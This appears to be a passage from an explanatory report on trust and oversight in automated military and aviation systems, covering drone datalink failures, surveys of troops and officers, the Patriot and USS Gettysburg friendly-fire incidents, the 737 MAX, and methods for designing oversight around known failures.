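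3. It changes its transponder code to alert air traffic controllers. In the United States, the code is 7400.
4. It flies a preset route at a preset height, clear of terrain and, if possible, of other traffic.
5. It circles at a chosen point and waits for contact.
6. If contact hasn't returned by a set time, or fuel runs low, it lands by itself or flies to a place where it can come down without hurting anyone.
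7. If contact does return, the operator checks the drone's position and condition before taking over.

The time limit in step 2 involves the same compromise as an alarm threshold. A short limit makes the drone abandon tasks because of harmless gaps, but with a 30-second limit, a drone flying at 100 metres per second travels 3 km before it responds to the loss.

The operator has to know this routine before launch because they can't check or change it once the link is lost. Four minutes after contact ends, a drone flying at 100 metres per second could be anywhere in a circle of about 1,800 square kilometres. Someone who knows its programmed route can narrow that to a short stretch of the route. Air traffic controllers, nearby pilots and soldiers on the ground need the same information.

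A routine that was safe at launch can also become unsafe. Two hours into a flight, the route home may run through a thunderstorm or another aircraft's working area. Crews therefore have to keep the routine up to date while the link is working, even though updating it seems least urgent then.

Crews accept that a datalink might fail, but the aircraft's programmed response to a lost link can fail too. In September 2009, a US crew lost control of an armed Reaper, a large remotely piloted aircraft, over Afghanistan, and an American fighter shot it down as it headed towards Tajikistan. In August 2010, the US Navy lost contact with a Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, in Maryland. A software fault kept it from returning as programmed, and it flew about 23 miles and entered restricted airspace around Washington before operators regained control.

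A 2014 Washington Post review of military records found that more than 400 large US military drones had been in major accidents since 2001, and that links had been disrupted or lost in more than a quarter of the worst crashes. The link problems didn't necessarily cause those crashes, since an electrical failure can bring down an aircraft and cut its link at the same time. The figures also leave out flights that lost their link and returned safely, so an operator can't use them to judge how dangerous a lost link usually is.

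### Relying less on the link

A drone depends less on its datalink when it can do more by itself. Military & Aerospace Electronics divides teaming between crewed and uncrewed aircraft into three layers. In the command layer, a pilot gives an order, such as to move to a new position. The autonomy layer, on board the drone, works out how to fly there within approved limits. The communications layer connects the two.

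Suppose a link drops at random, once every 20 minutes on average. A pilot who must steer continuously for 10 minutes has a 61% chance of finishing without an interruption (e⁻⁰·⁵ ≈ 0.61). A pilot who needs only 5 seconds to send an order has a 99.6% chance, and can resend the order later if the link drops.

Corrections are harder to postpone. If the drone chooses the wrong target, the operator needs the link at that moment and a picture good enough to notice the mistake. A drone that sends back only its position and speed uses little of the link's capacity, but the operator can't spot a wrong target from those numbers.

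Imagine replacing the invented drone with a more autonomous one that gets 88% of its tasks right by itself, whatever the state of the link. When the link is good, its operator notices and corrects half of its mistakes, which raises its success rate to 94%. Overall, it succeeds in

0.80 × 94% + 0.20 × 88% = 92.8%

of tasks. Under the payoffs used earlier for the reliance rule, that earns 6.4 points per task, exactly what the original drone earned for an operator who watched the link and postponed tasks when it degraded. If the operator stopped correcting mistakes, the new drone would succeed 88% of the time and earn 4.0 points. So the new drone still depends on the link, but for supervision instead of steering. An operator who sees only its good overall record may not notice how much of that record comes from their own corrections.

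More autonomy is one of several ways to cope with an unreliable link, and each gives something up.

| Remedy | What it gives | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger or additional radio links | Fewer dropouts, with the operator still in control | Money, weight and power, and links that share a relay can still fail together |
| Fibre-optic cable | A clear picture and no exposure to radio interference | Range, speed and carrying capacity, and the cable can snag or break |
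| Preplanned behaviour | Predictable actions without a link | The ability to respond to anything the planner didn't foresee |
| Onboard autonomy | The ability to continue a changing task without a link | Some predictability, and the operator's chance to correct mistakes while the link is down |

Both sides in Ukraine have used fibre-optic drones, which unwind a thin cable as they fly. The cable suits a small drone on a one-way trip of perhaps 10 or 20 km, but not a jet that must manoeuvre beside a fighter for hundreds of miles. A preplanned route works much better for returning to base than for finding moving vehicles. Designers can combine the remedies, for instance by letting a drone finish a harmless task without a link but making it return to base if it was about to use a weapon.

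Ukraine's use of small drones shows how much unreliability users will accept when each machine is cheap. Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence institute, estimated that Ukraine lost around 90% of the drones it used between February and July 2022. Quadcopters averaged about three flights, and about a third of all drone missions succeeded. In February 2025, RUSI's Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds reported that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, failed to reach their targets. If a drone costs $500 and 70% fail, Ukraine spends about $1,700 for each one that arrives, which is still little compared with the cost of the vehicle it may destroy.

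Those failures also include drones that soldiers shot down, that broke, or that had unskilled pilots, so they don't show how often the link failed. But some evidence suggests that depending less on the link helps. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the rate of successful attacks from 10–20% to about 70–80%. This wasn't a controlled comparison, and crews may have used the better drones on easier targets. Still, the difference is large enough to explain why armies want the software despite losing some control.

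### Fighter pilots directing drones

The US Air Force is now testing this combination of a link and onboard autonomy with its drone wingmen, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft. In October 2025, an F-22 pilot over Nevada used a tablet to direct an MQ-20 Avenger, an older drone that stands in for the new ones (Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025)). General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Manned-Unmanned Teaming With F-22 and MQ-20* (2026), a statement by the MQ-20's maker, describes another flight, in California, in which the F-22 pilot told the drone to manoeuvre, change its route, patrol an area and engage an airborne threat.

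A test with an F-35 followed in spring 2026. The F-35 stayed on the ground while the MQ-20 drone flew. According to General Atomics' May 2026 statement, the pilot used a tablet in the cockpit to send commands to the drone, which was beyond the range of direct radio. *F-35 Controls General Atomics Drone in CCA Autonomy Test*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, adds that the commands went through a satellite in low Earth orbit and that the drone sent back its location, altitude and velocity. Such satellites are far closer than geostationary ones, which shortens the delay, but they move across the sky, so the link has to keep switching between them.

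In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot directed one of the new drone wingmen for the first time, a YFQ-44A built by Anduril. The pilot issued "high-level tactical directives" and the drone's software carried them out (D'Urso (2026), in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). Crewed fighters had flown beside the new drones that summer without controlling them. By November, Shield AI's autonomy software had flown several wingmen in formation and through tactics for fighting aircraft beyond visual range (Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*).

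These flights show that pilots can give brief orders and that the software can act on them. They provide much less evidence about link failures. General Atomics did not report how often the link dropped in either of its 2026 tests, or what the drone would have done if the link had dropped, though the company's president praised the "flawless execution" of the F-22 test. The F-35 test flight lasted 3.5 hours, according to Autonodyne, which made the tablet software. A link that failed once every 10 hours on average would have a 70% chance of completing a flight of that length without failing.

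The F-35 pilot also wasn't flying an aircraft at the time, so the test is weak evidence about workload in combat. In a more useful test of trust, the testers would cut the link when the pilot didn't expect it, ask the pilot to predict where the drone had gone and what it was doing, and compare the prediction with the drone's actual path.

### Whether troops under fire accept remote aircraft

When a drone's datalink fails, the soldiers who called for an air strike may suffer rather than the drone's operator. They may be a few dozen metres from the enemy, while the drone's crew is thousands of miles away. In 2014 and early 2015, Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald therefore asked about 450 Americans who arrange such strikes what they wanted overhead. They surveyed and interviewed joint terminal attack controllers, who direct strikes from the ground, and joint fires observers, who give them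 information about targets.

Most preferred crewed aircraft when the danger was high. Almost 90% preferred them in scenarios with the enemy close by and a high risk of friendly fire, and 63% did in scenarios with a high risk to both aircrew and ground troops. In interviews, controllers also said they would take one crewed A-10, an attack aircraft popular with ground troops, over ten remotely piloted aircraft.

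Askonas and Howard (2018), in *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones*, object that the A-10 question appeals to affection for a familiar aircraft, and compare it to asking a cavalryman in 1913 about horseless carriages. But the question compares aircraft of the same type, so differences in speed or weapons can't explain the answer. Concern about the datalink could also explain it, because ten remotely piloted A-10s that share a satellite relay could all lose contact at once, while the crewed one could keep flying.

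Askonas and Howard attribute the survey results mainly to unfamiliarity, since most controllers had little chance to work with armed drones before about 2010. They also point out that remote pilots can ignore danger to their aircraft when helping troops. They count one documented case of a drone killing or injuring US troops by friendly fire in Iraq and Afghanistan, compared with dozens involving crewed aircraft. They acknowledge that there were more crewed aircraft, so these counts don't show which was safer per strike.

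Macdonald and Schneider (2018), in *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, tested the unfamiliarity explanation with their own data. On average, only 20% of the aircraft respondents had controlled were uncrewed. Those with above-average experience of drones were slightly more likely to prefer them, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.308). Support for drones was about twice as high among controllers with above-average contact with drone pilots, but this difference wasn't significant either (p = 0.1146). These results leave the effect of familiarity uncertain, and controllers who already liked drones may have sought more contact with the crews.

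Anderson, Blair and colleagues (2018), a group that included experienced drone pilots, replied with combat records in *Trust, Troops, and Reapers*. They report that over 70% of Reaper strikes in Sirte, Libya, were "danger close", meaning near enough to friendly forces to put them at significant risk of injury. Some were within 25 metres. Nearly 90% of Schneider and Macdonald's respondents had preferred a crewed aircraft in almost exactly this situation. In Manbij, Syria, Predators (an earlier, smaller type) and Reapers fired more than 300 missiles, accounting for about 40% of coalition strikes there.

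They attribute this to controllers choosing the aircraft that suits the job. The smallest guided bombs that fighters usually carry could kill friendly soldiers near the target, while a Reaper has smaller missiles and can watch an alley for hours. A fighter is better for destroying a building. Controllers also used the two together, and drones guided weapons dropped by fighters more than 1,512 times.

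The strike records are strong evidence that controllers were willing to use drones. Macdonald and Schneider defined trust as that willingness, so by their definition the records count heavily against a general lack of trust. But willingness to use a machine differs from trust as an attitude. A controller might call on a Reaper because it is already overhead, or because only its missile is small enough, and still wish it had a pilot on board.

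Anderson and colleagues also criticise the survey's methods, with good reason. The survey included joint fires observers, who have no authority to direct close air support strikes. Schneider and Macdonald recruited respondents through snowball sampling, in which participants suggest others, who may share their opinions. They also didn't record which respondents belonged to special operations units, where experience with drones was most common. The critics flew drones or worked with them, so they had an interest in the answer, but that doesn't weaken these particular points.

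Earlier doubts may have been reasonable. From September 2001, by their figures, Air Force Predator crews received less than 4% as much training time per flight hour as fighter crews. A controller who hesitated to rely on those crews might have been well calibrated to them, though perhaps not to the better-trained crews who followed. The survey closed in early 2015, as the air campaign against the Islamic State was growing, and controllers may well have changed their minds since.

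Neither side reported how much the preference for crewed aircraft came from worry about the datalink. Macdonald and Schneider suggest that better communications, or stationing pilots closer to the troops for direct radio contact, might increase trust. Anderson and colleagues reply that drone crews had considered direct links years earlier and found better methods. Whether the pilot sits in the cockpit also matters less for newer machines. The Hoover Institution, describing a later book by Schneider and Macdonald, says the image of expensive drones controlled from across the globe now looks outdated beside the cheap drones used in current wars.

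### What officers want from AI weapons

Later surveys measure trust in AI directly. For *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) surveyed nearly 100 officers in October 2023 at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which educate officers who may become generals and admirals. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled military technology in a hypothetical war with a powerful rival, and after each one rated their trust in working with the technology from 1 to 5. Lushenko randomly varied nine attributes covering how US forces used the technology, what resulted and who oversaw it. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) applies a similar method to AI for strategic decisions.

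Officers trusted the technology more when it was precise, had a human supervisor and was used for non-lethal tasks, such as collecting intelligence. They also trusted it more if it protected friendly forces, contributed to the mission, caused few civilian casualties and complied with international law. Their trust dropped sharply when it carried out lethal strikes autonomously. One officer wanted more than 95% accuracy from a strike system with no human to hold accountable.

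In November 2023, Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 officer cadets. They trusted the technology more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept less accurate versions, particularly if these contributed most to the mission. The officers gave over 800 ratings and the cadets over 4,000. Repeated ratings help show which attributes matter, because researchers can compare answers from the same person. Lushenko doesn't claim that repeated ratings make a convenience sample representative, and they don't.

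The officers' preferences are hard to satisfy together in the war they were asked to imagine. They wanted human supervision, which requires a datalink when the machine is far away, and a powerful rival is the enemy most able to disrupt that link. A commander who approves a drone because a person supervises it may therefore have to decide what it may do when the link is lost. Letting the drone continue a strike alone would remove the supervision that made officers trust it, while making it stop would mean abandoning the mission.

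Surveys about imagined machines can't show how soldiers would respond after working with a real one. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe a US Army project that collected data from 114 soldiers at six events, including a tabletop exercise, virtual simulations, mock battles and live firing. A statistical analysis suggested that the project's questionnaire might not measure trust clearly, so it needs more work. The researchers were still analysing their data in 2025.

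The live-fire event could be especially informative because eighteen soldiers, in three groups, used armed drones that performed with varying success, so the researchers can check whether trust followed performance. The exercise ended when all three drones had broken. An armed four-legged robot also malfunctioned, and only four of its six operators managed to adjust its sights and finish a round of practice.

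## When an accepted weakness is no longer watched

A fault that people have lived with for months gets much less attention than a robot breaking down in the middle of an exercise, though the familiar fault may be more dangerous. A crew that agrees to fly with an unreliable datalink usually assumes that somebody will monitor it, but the monitoring can lapse without anyone deciding to stop.

### Complacency, automation bias and normalisation

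Complacency, or checking a machine too little, is easily confused with automation bias and normalisation. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine despite contrary evidence. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to help human overseers stay aware of this tendency. Normalisation is treating a known fault as ordinary because nothing has yet gone wrong. The sociologist Diane Vaughan traced this process in the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had found damaged seals in the booster rockets after earlier flights, but each shuttle had returned safely, and NASA gradually came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk.

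A complacent drone operator stops looking at the link display. An operator with automation bias looks at it and sees that the picture is two minutes old, but still believes the drone's report that the road is clear. A squadron has normalised the fault when the link drops every afternoon, nobody logs it any more, and new pilots learn to expect it. Telling operators to check more often might cure complacency, but it would not help an operator who checks the display and still believes the report.

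Checking rarely is complacency only if more checking would have been worthwhile. A check is worth making when

q × d × L > c

where q is the chance that the machine is wrong, d is the chance that the check would reveal the error, L is the loss the operator would then avoid, and c is the cost of the check. Suppose a machine is wrong once in 1,000 uses, a check reveals the error nine times in ten, and an undetected error costs 10,000 times as much as a check. The check is then worth 0.001 × 0.9 × 10,000 = 9 times what it costs. If an error cost only 500 times as much as a check, the check would be worth less than half its cost, and skipping it would be sensible. In both cases 999 checks in 1,000 find nothing wrong, so operators can't tell from their own experience which case they are in.

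### Why steady machines get less attention

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Participants in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system dealt with engine malfunctions, and they had to step in when it missed one. The system caught a constant 87.5% or 56.25% of malfunctions for some participants and alternated between those two rates every ten minutes for others.

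After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. On average, they detected about 33% of failures, compared with 82% for the other group. When watching the engine was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether the automation's reliability was constant or varied. Some of the neglect may therefore have been a sensible way to divide attention between three tasks, but the detection rates alone can't show how much.

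Taken at face value, these rates imply that the less reliable machine would end up with fewer uncorrected malfunctions, though its operator would work much harder. In 100 malfunctions, automation with a constant reliability of 87.5% leaves 12.5 for the operator, who misses about 8. Automation whose reliability alternates leaves 28, of which the operator misses about 5. The alternating machine's advantage disappears once the constant machine is about 95% reliable, because the constant machine then leaves only 5 malfunctions even if the operator catches none. Complacency could still matter with such a machine, because malfunctions are not equally serious and one of the remaining five might destroy the aircraft.

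In 1997, the same researchers moved the automated gauges to the centre of the screen and detection was still poor, so people hadn't simply overlooked a display at the edge. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, studied how reliability, trust, experience and the difficulty of monitoring affect complacency. Hemant Bhana (2010), summarising this research for the Flight Safety Foundation, explains that people are more likely to assume automation is working when monitoring it takes more mental effort.

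The good results from people with nothing else to do may not extend to long shifts, because a half-hour laboratory session can't reproduce those conditions. Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) quotes an American general who described a missile crew's work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The general's crews operated Patriot, an air-defence system that can fire by itself in automatic mode unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

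The best evidence of normalisation concerns identification friend or foe (IFF), which works for aircraft much as the laser query and transponder did for soldiers. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the version then in use performed very poorly in the war and had already performed poorly in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that there had never been enough support to fix it properly. People had evidently got used to the fault. But the board did not establish why it had not been properly fixed, and a lack of money or a hard technical problem could explain this as well as habit could.

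Misclassification wasn't new either. Hawley, an Army psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, recalls anecdotal reports of close calls in the 1991 Gulf War, when the automatic mode misclassified or misidentified what it was tracking. Similar incidents occurred in later tests. The original guidance was not to use automatic mode at all, but after 1991 the Army grew confident in the system and cut its crews' training and experience. Hawley warned against this in a 1992 paper, so he has some interest in showing that the accidents were predictable, but the board's findings on training and operator control support him.

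The Army taught its crews to trust the software, without question according to Hawley, and its own inquiry criticised their training for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers who controlled Patriot had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of their skills in tracking other aircraft had declined. Course slides published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) list false targets among the things Patriot simulators did not prepare operators for. Yet Robert Riggs, a reporter who accompanied a Patriot battery during the war, describes operators seeing missiles that did not exist and friendly aircraft labelled as missiles (*PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004)).

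The system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. Afterwards, commanders had units keep their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before anything fired. This precaution contributed to the next accident. When a ballistic missile seemed to be approaching, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. The officer had either not known or forgotten that the battalion's batteries were still in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired.

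Hawley's accounts differ on what the machine got wrong. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), he writes that Patriot misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The later paper says that radar interference created a false missile track, and that the interceptor found the F/A-18 when it searched for its target. If the later account is right, the crew may not have known that they were firing at an aircraft. They would have needed to ask whether there was a missile at all, not whether the F/A-18 was friendly.

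Hawley attributes the shootdowns partly to automation bias, which he defines broadly enough to include poor monitoring. But he stresses that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. Their experience gave them little reason to doubt that training, since at least 58 of the 60 or so Patriot units in the war never shot down a friendly aircraft.

Automation also did much of what the Army wanted. Patriot units engaged all nine of the ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the board counted eight certain successes and one probable one. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties over the same period. If Patriot had mistaken just one sortie in 5,000 for a missile, it would have given about eight false missile warnings alongside nine correct ones, so its missile warnings would have been right only about half the time.

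### Known faults aboard the Gettysburg

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew of the first jet ejected just before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target.

The ship had been having trouble with both systems that should have identified the jets. According to the Navy investigation quoted in The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, Link 16, the network that shares aircraft positions, had been "noticeably degraded" for weeks. Several sailors told investigators that IFF often failed, for example by showing out-of-date returns or failing to match the ship's other tracking data. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the strike group left the IFF faults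 essentially unaddressed, and that Link 16 was down for about three hours the evening before the shootdown.

Sailors who knew about the faults did not properly report them up the chain of command. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a shift change while the jets were returning then brought in operators who did not know that IFF was malfunctioning. Investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

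Normalisation therefore describes the weeks before the accident better than the accident itself. The crew as a whole had grown used to the ship's faults, but the people on watch could not allow for a fault they hadn't heard about. They saw the jets as unknown contacts and, like the soldiers with the laser device, needed to know how often friends failed to reply. For example, if 18 friendly aircraft and 2 missiles approach a ship and IFF fails to identify half the aircraft, 9 of the 11 unknown contacts are friendly.

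Investigators found that the crew had other evidence, "multiple data points" that pointed to friendly aircraft, and concluded that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown (Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*). They also faulted the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology (Breaking Defense, 2025) and called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". The crew's error looks like automation bias, although a crew that had just come under missile attack might also have misread the evidence out of fear or haste.

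The faults were more dangerous together than any one of them alone. The Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, the radar plane overhead also had problems, and the ship had worked with the strike group on only 7 of the previous 45 days. If a ship has four independent ways to recognise a friend and each fails one time in ten, all four fail together one time in 10,000. With two already broken, the remaining two fail together one time in 100. Someone who considers each fault separately may find each tolerable and miss this hundredfold increase. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, admitted that he had failed to assess the strike group's total accumulated risk.

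The Navy blacked out many of the investigators' conclusions, so it is uncertain how much weight they gave to the equipment. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the official summary, attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, weak backup among the crew and a lack of cohesion, and leaves out the equipment faults. But a senior officer told reporters that the IFF software problem affected ships "across the board", and the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the combat system on these ships.

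### The 737 MAX and failures nobody mentioned

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed the following March, killing 157. Both planes were Boeing 737 MAXs. Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023), in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, explain that a sensor gave false readings of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Software called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down. They blame erroneous code, but the software worked as Boeing had designed it, and that design let it act on a single sensor.

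Before the first crash, Boeing's pilot manuals did not explain MCAS, and Indonesian investigators listed this among the contributing factors in 2019. The Lion Air pilots had never heard of the system, so they could hardly have been complacent about it. The aircraft had suffered the same fault on its previous flight, when the crew cut off the electric motor that was moving the tail and landed safely. Their written report left out important symptoms, so the next crew, like the new watch on the Gettysburg, took over without being warned of the fault.

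Boeing knew more than the pilots did about the risk of a false MCAS activation. It had assumed that a crew would recognise and counter one within seconds, but US congressional investigators reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing had in effect accepted a weakness on the pilots' behalf and counted on them to manage it.

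The Ethiopian pilots were better informed, because Boeing and the US regulator had issued instructions after the first crash. They cut off the electric motor, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand as instructed. Operators who know about a failure still need a response that works in the conditions where it happens.

### Taking more risk because the machine protects

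Behavioural adaptation happens when people take more risk because they believe a system protects them. Christianson and colleagues give the example of drivers with anti-lock brakes, who drove faster and closer to the car in front than drivers without them. Drivers using adaptive cruise control are also more likely to look at a phone. At 30 metres per second, a driver who looks at a phone for two seconds travels 60 metres without seeing the road, which is harmless unless the sensors miss something. Adaptation can therefore make a weakness more dangerous even if the machine fails no more often.

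Researchers disagree about how much adaptation matters. The economist Sam Peltzman concluded in 1975 that American car safety rules had not reduced road deaths, because drivers who felt safer drove more dangerously and put pedestrians at greater risk. Later findings were less clear-cut. For example, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found in 2003 that American seat belt laws had reduced deaths overall, with no significant sign of riskier driving. The results may differ partly because drivers can feel better brakes working every day but feel a seat belt's protection only in a crash.

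Pilots would have to take far more risk to cancel the benefit of Auto GCAS, but a smaller increase would cancel the benefit of a less effective device. If a device prevents 20% of accidents, taking 25% more risk cancels its benefit, and if it prevents half of them, taking twice as much risk does. Peltzman's result is therefore fairly plausible for modest improvements and much less so for large ones. Even a smaller increase in risk can matter, though, because it may fall on someone the device does not protect, such as a pedestrian.

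### Doing by hand what the machine could do

Operators can also watch a weakness so closely that they hardly use the machine. In 2020 the US Army tested armed robotic vehicles at Fort Carson, Colorado, which soldiers controlled from inside a crewed vehicle. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) reports that the soldiers did many tasks by hand and were slow to use the new technology, even after substantial training.

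Four crews each fired at targets in seven engagements, and they reached the qualifying score of 70 out of 100 in 23 of the 28. Three crews averaged more than 85 points, while the least experienced averaged 43. But the soldiers who drove the robots rated them only 1.6 out of 7 for trustworthiness on average, and the gunners rated them 3.5. The gunners also thought poorly of the self-driving function, which they had not used. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the drivers may have influenced them, in which case distrust can spread from person to person as well as from one machine to another.

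It isn't clear that the soldiers were wrong to do tasks by hand. The vehicles were at an early stage of development and had technical problems, and safety limits restricted their speed when they drove autonomously. The experiment can't show whether this was disuse, because it did not compare the crews' scores with and without the automation. Even with that comparison, 12 soldiers would have been too few to settle much.

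A 2015 helicopter crash seems a clearer case, but the evidence is weak. Eleven people died when a Black Hawk crew became disoriented in fog at night over the Gulf of Mexico. The crew had set up the automatic hover but switched it on far too late. In *How Automation Distrust Leads to Pilot Deaths*, Brill, Rupert and Swanberg (2017) attribute the deaths to distrust, although disoriented pilots might delay for other reasons.

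Organisations can overreact too. After the second Patriot shootdown, the Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission. Hawley says that the order took Patriot out of the fight and that it was lucky no more missiles came.

### Telling informed acceptance from habit

An operator who has good reason to leave a machine alone looks much like one who has stopped paying attention, and what they say about their trust doesn't distinguish them very well. Habit can also keep operators checking. Bhana surveyed 273 experienced airline pilots and found that many had made checking into a habit. They read each change of autopilot mode aloud, or asked the other pilot to confirm what they had entered. One pilot assumed that the autopilot would fail whenever it was about to level off at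 a chosen altitude, and others were especially watchful when it changed modes. Unlike general suspicion, such habits are specific to a known weakness.

But these pilots were reporting their own behavior. One, who had flown jets for 36 years and now assessed other pilots, said most of those he flew with didn't check the automation against the basic instruments. Pilots can also do a spoken check by rote, saying the right words without looking.

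Supervisors can observe the difference more directly:

| Test | Result with informed acceptance | Result when watching has lapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the operator, without notice, how the machine can fail today | Names the failure, its signs and the response | Says that the machine is reliable, or describes a fault repaired long ago |
| Record checks in safe and risky conditions | Checks increase when the failure is more likely | Checks stay the same or disappear |
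| Introduce an unexpected failure in a simulator | Notices it the first time | Notices only after it has done harm |
| Give the operator evidence that contradicts the machine | Investigates or delays if there is time | Follows the machine |
| Compare fault reports with automatic equipment logs | Reports continue as long as the fault does | Reports stop while the fault continues |
| Question the new shift after a handover | Knows what the last shift knew | Believes that everything works |

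The first test detects ignorance as well as complacency. On the Gettysburg, asking the new watch about IFF would probably have exposed the problem within a minute.

The second test can't rely on the average number of checks alone. Suppose storms cover a quarter of a drone's flying time and often disrupt its link. One operator checks the link display 12 times an hour in all weather. Another checks 6 times an hour in clear weather and 30 times an hour in storms, which also averages 12. Only the second operator is using what they know about the weakness.

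The two simulator tests help separate complacency from automation bias. If an operator misses a failure, a record of which displays they looked at, together with questions about what they saw, shows whether they never checked or checked and believed the machine anyway. The failure has to be a surprise, and supervisors need to test a fair number of people. Even if all 20 operators tested notice the failure, supervisors can be 95% confident only that more than about 86% of similar operators would. Operators who expect a test may also be more alert than usual, so good simulator results are weaker evidence about an ordinary night shift than bad ones.

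Comparing reports with equipment logs is the most direct test of normalisation, because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory or honesty. If the link drops 40 times a month all year but crews report 35 drops in January and 3 in December, the decline reflects a change in the crews. They may have stopped reporting because nobody responded, so a supervisor should check what happened to the January reports before blaming them.

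## Designing human oversight around known failures

If a supervisor compares crews' reports with equipment logs and finds that a fault is still there, someone has to decide what operators should do about it. "Keep an eye on the link" is a poor instruction because the operator doesn't know what to look for, what to do when they see it, or how long they have to do it.

### From a failure to an action

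A better instruction covers the condition in which the failure occurs, the sign of it, the time left to act, the action to take, and a fallback in case the action fails or comes too late. For the invented drone's datalink, it might look like this:

| Part of the instruction | Fading datalink |
|---|---|
| Condition | High ground comes between the drone and its relay |
| Sign | The latest picture is more than 2 seconds old |
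| Time available | About 40 seconds before contact ends |
| Operator's action | Postpone the task and send the drone to a holding point |
| Fallback | If contact ends first, the drone flies to the holding point by itself |

These figures are invented too, but a real team could get them from flight logs. The time available is easy to leave out, though it often determines whether the rest can work. If the operator needs 15 of the 40 seconds to decide and send the order, they have 25 seconds to notice that the picture is old. An operator who looks at the link display once a minute has a 25 ÷ 60 = 42% chance of noticing in time. Looking every 25 seconds would be enough, but it would take attention from other work for the whole flight. A warning tone would alert the operator almost at once, but they might come to ignore it if most delays cleared up harmlessly.

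Filling in the same table for other failures shows where an operator can't help. Auto GCAS had to fly the recovery itself because a pilot's reaction takes longer than the time available. On the Gettysburg, the new watch didn't know about the condition. The Ethiopian pilots knew which action to take, but it didn't work at the speed they were flying. A drone that misreads a new type of camouflage may give no sign of the error, so watching the screen more closely wouldn't help. The operator would need a rule that applies every time, such as confirming each target with a second sensor.

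### Analysing failures before deployment

Operators usually discover these gaps after an accident. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose a way for engineers to look for them while they are still designing the system. It has five steps:

1. Draw a diagram of the work, with separate lanes for the person and the machine. Each observes, makes sense of what it observes, decides and acts, possibly at very different speeds.
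2. Mark every point where information or an order passes between them.
3. Apply a general list of failure types to each of those points.
4. Rewrite each failure in terms of the actual job.
5. Trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

For step 3, Larwood and colleagues suggest asking whether people will use the machine's output as its designer intended, which draws on the older categories of misuse, disuse and abuse. They also give six questions about the output itself. The last column of this table adds a possible aid for the operator if the answer is unfavourable.

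| Property | Question | What might help the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often is the output acceptable? | Separate figures for each kind of output |
| Bias | Do unacceptable outputs follow a lasting pattern? | A description of the pattern in terms they can see |
| Variability | Does the same input always produce the same output? | A second run before relying on the first |
| Stability | Does a small change in the input change the output a lot? | A recommendation that changes only when another is clearly better |
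| Uncertainty | Does the machine allow for doubtful inputs and report its own doubt? | The doubt displayed beside the answer |
| Robustness | Does performance fall gradually near the edge of the design conditions? | A warning before the edge |

Bias is often the easiest of these failures for an operator to manage, because people can learn to anticipate errors that follow a pattern, but not random ones.

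Larwood and colleagues illustrate the method with an imaginary tool for air traffic controllers. When a pilot unexpectedly asks to land, the tool recommends where to put the aircraft in the landing sequence. The controller can accept the recommendation or use their own plan. An incident in December 2023 inspired the example, when a busy controller missed a chance to land an aircraft earlier after the crew had declared a fuel emergency.

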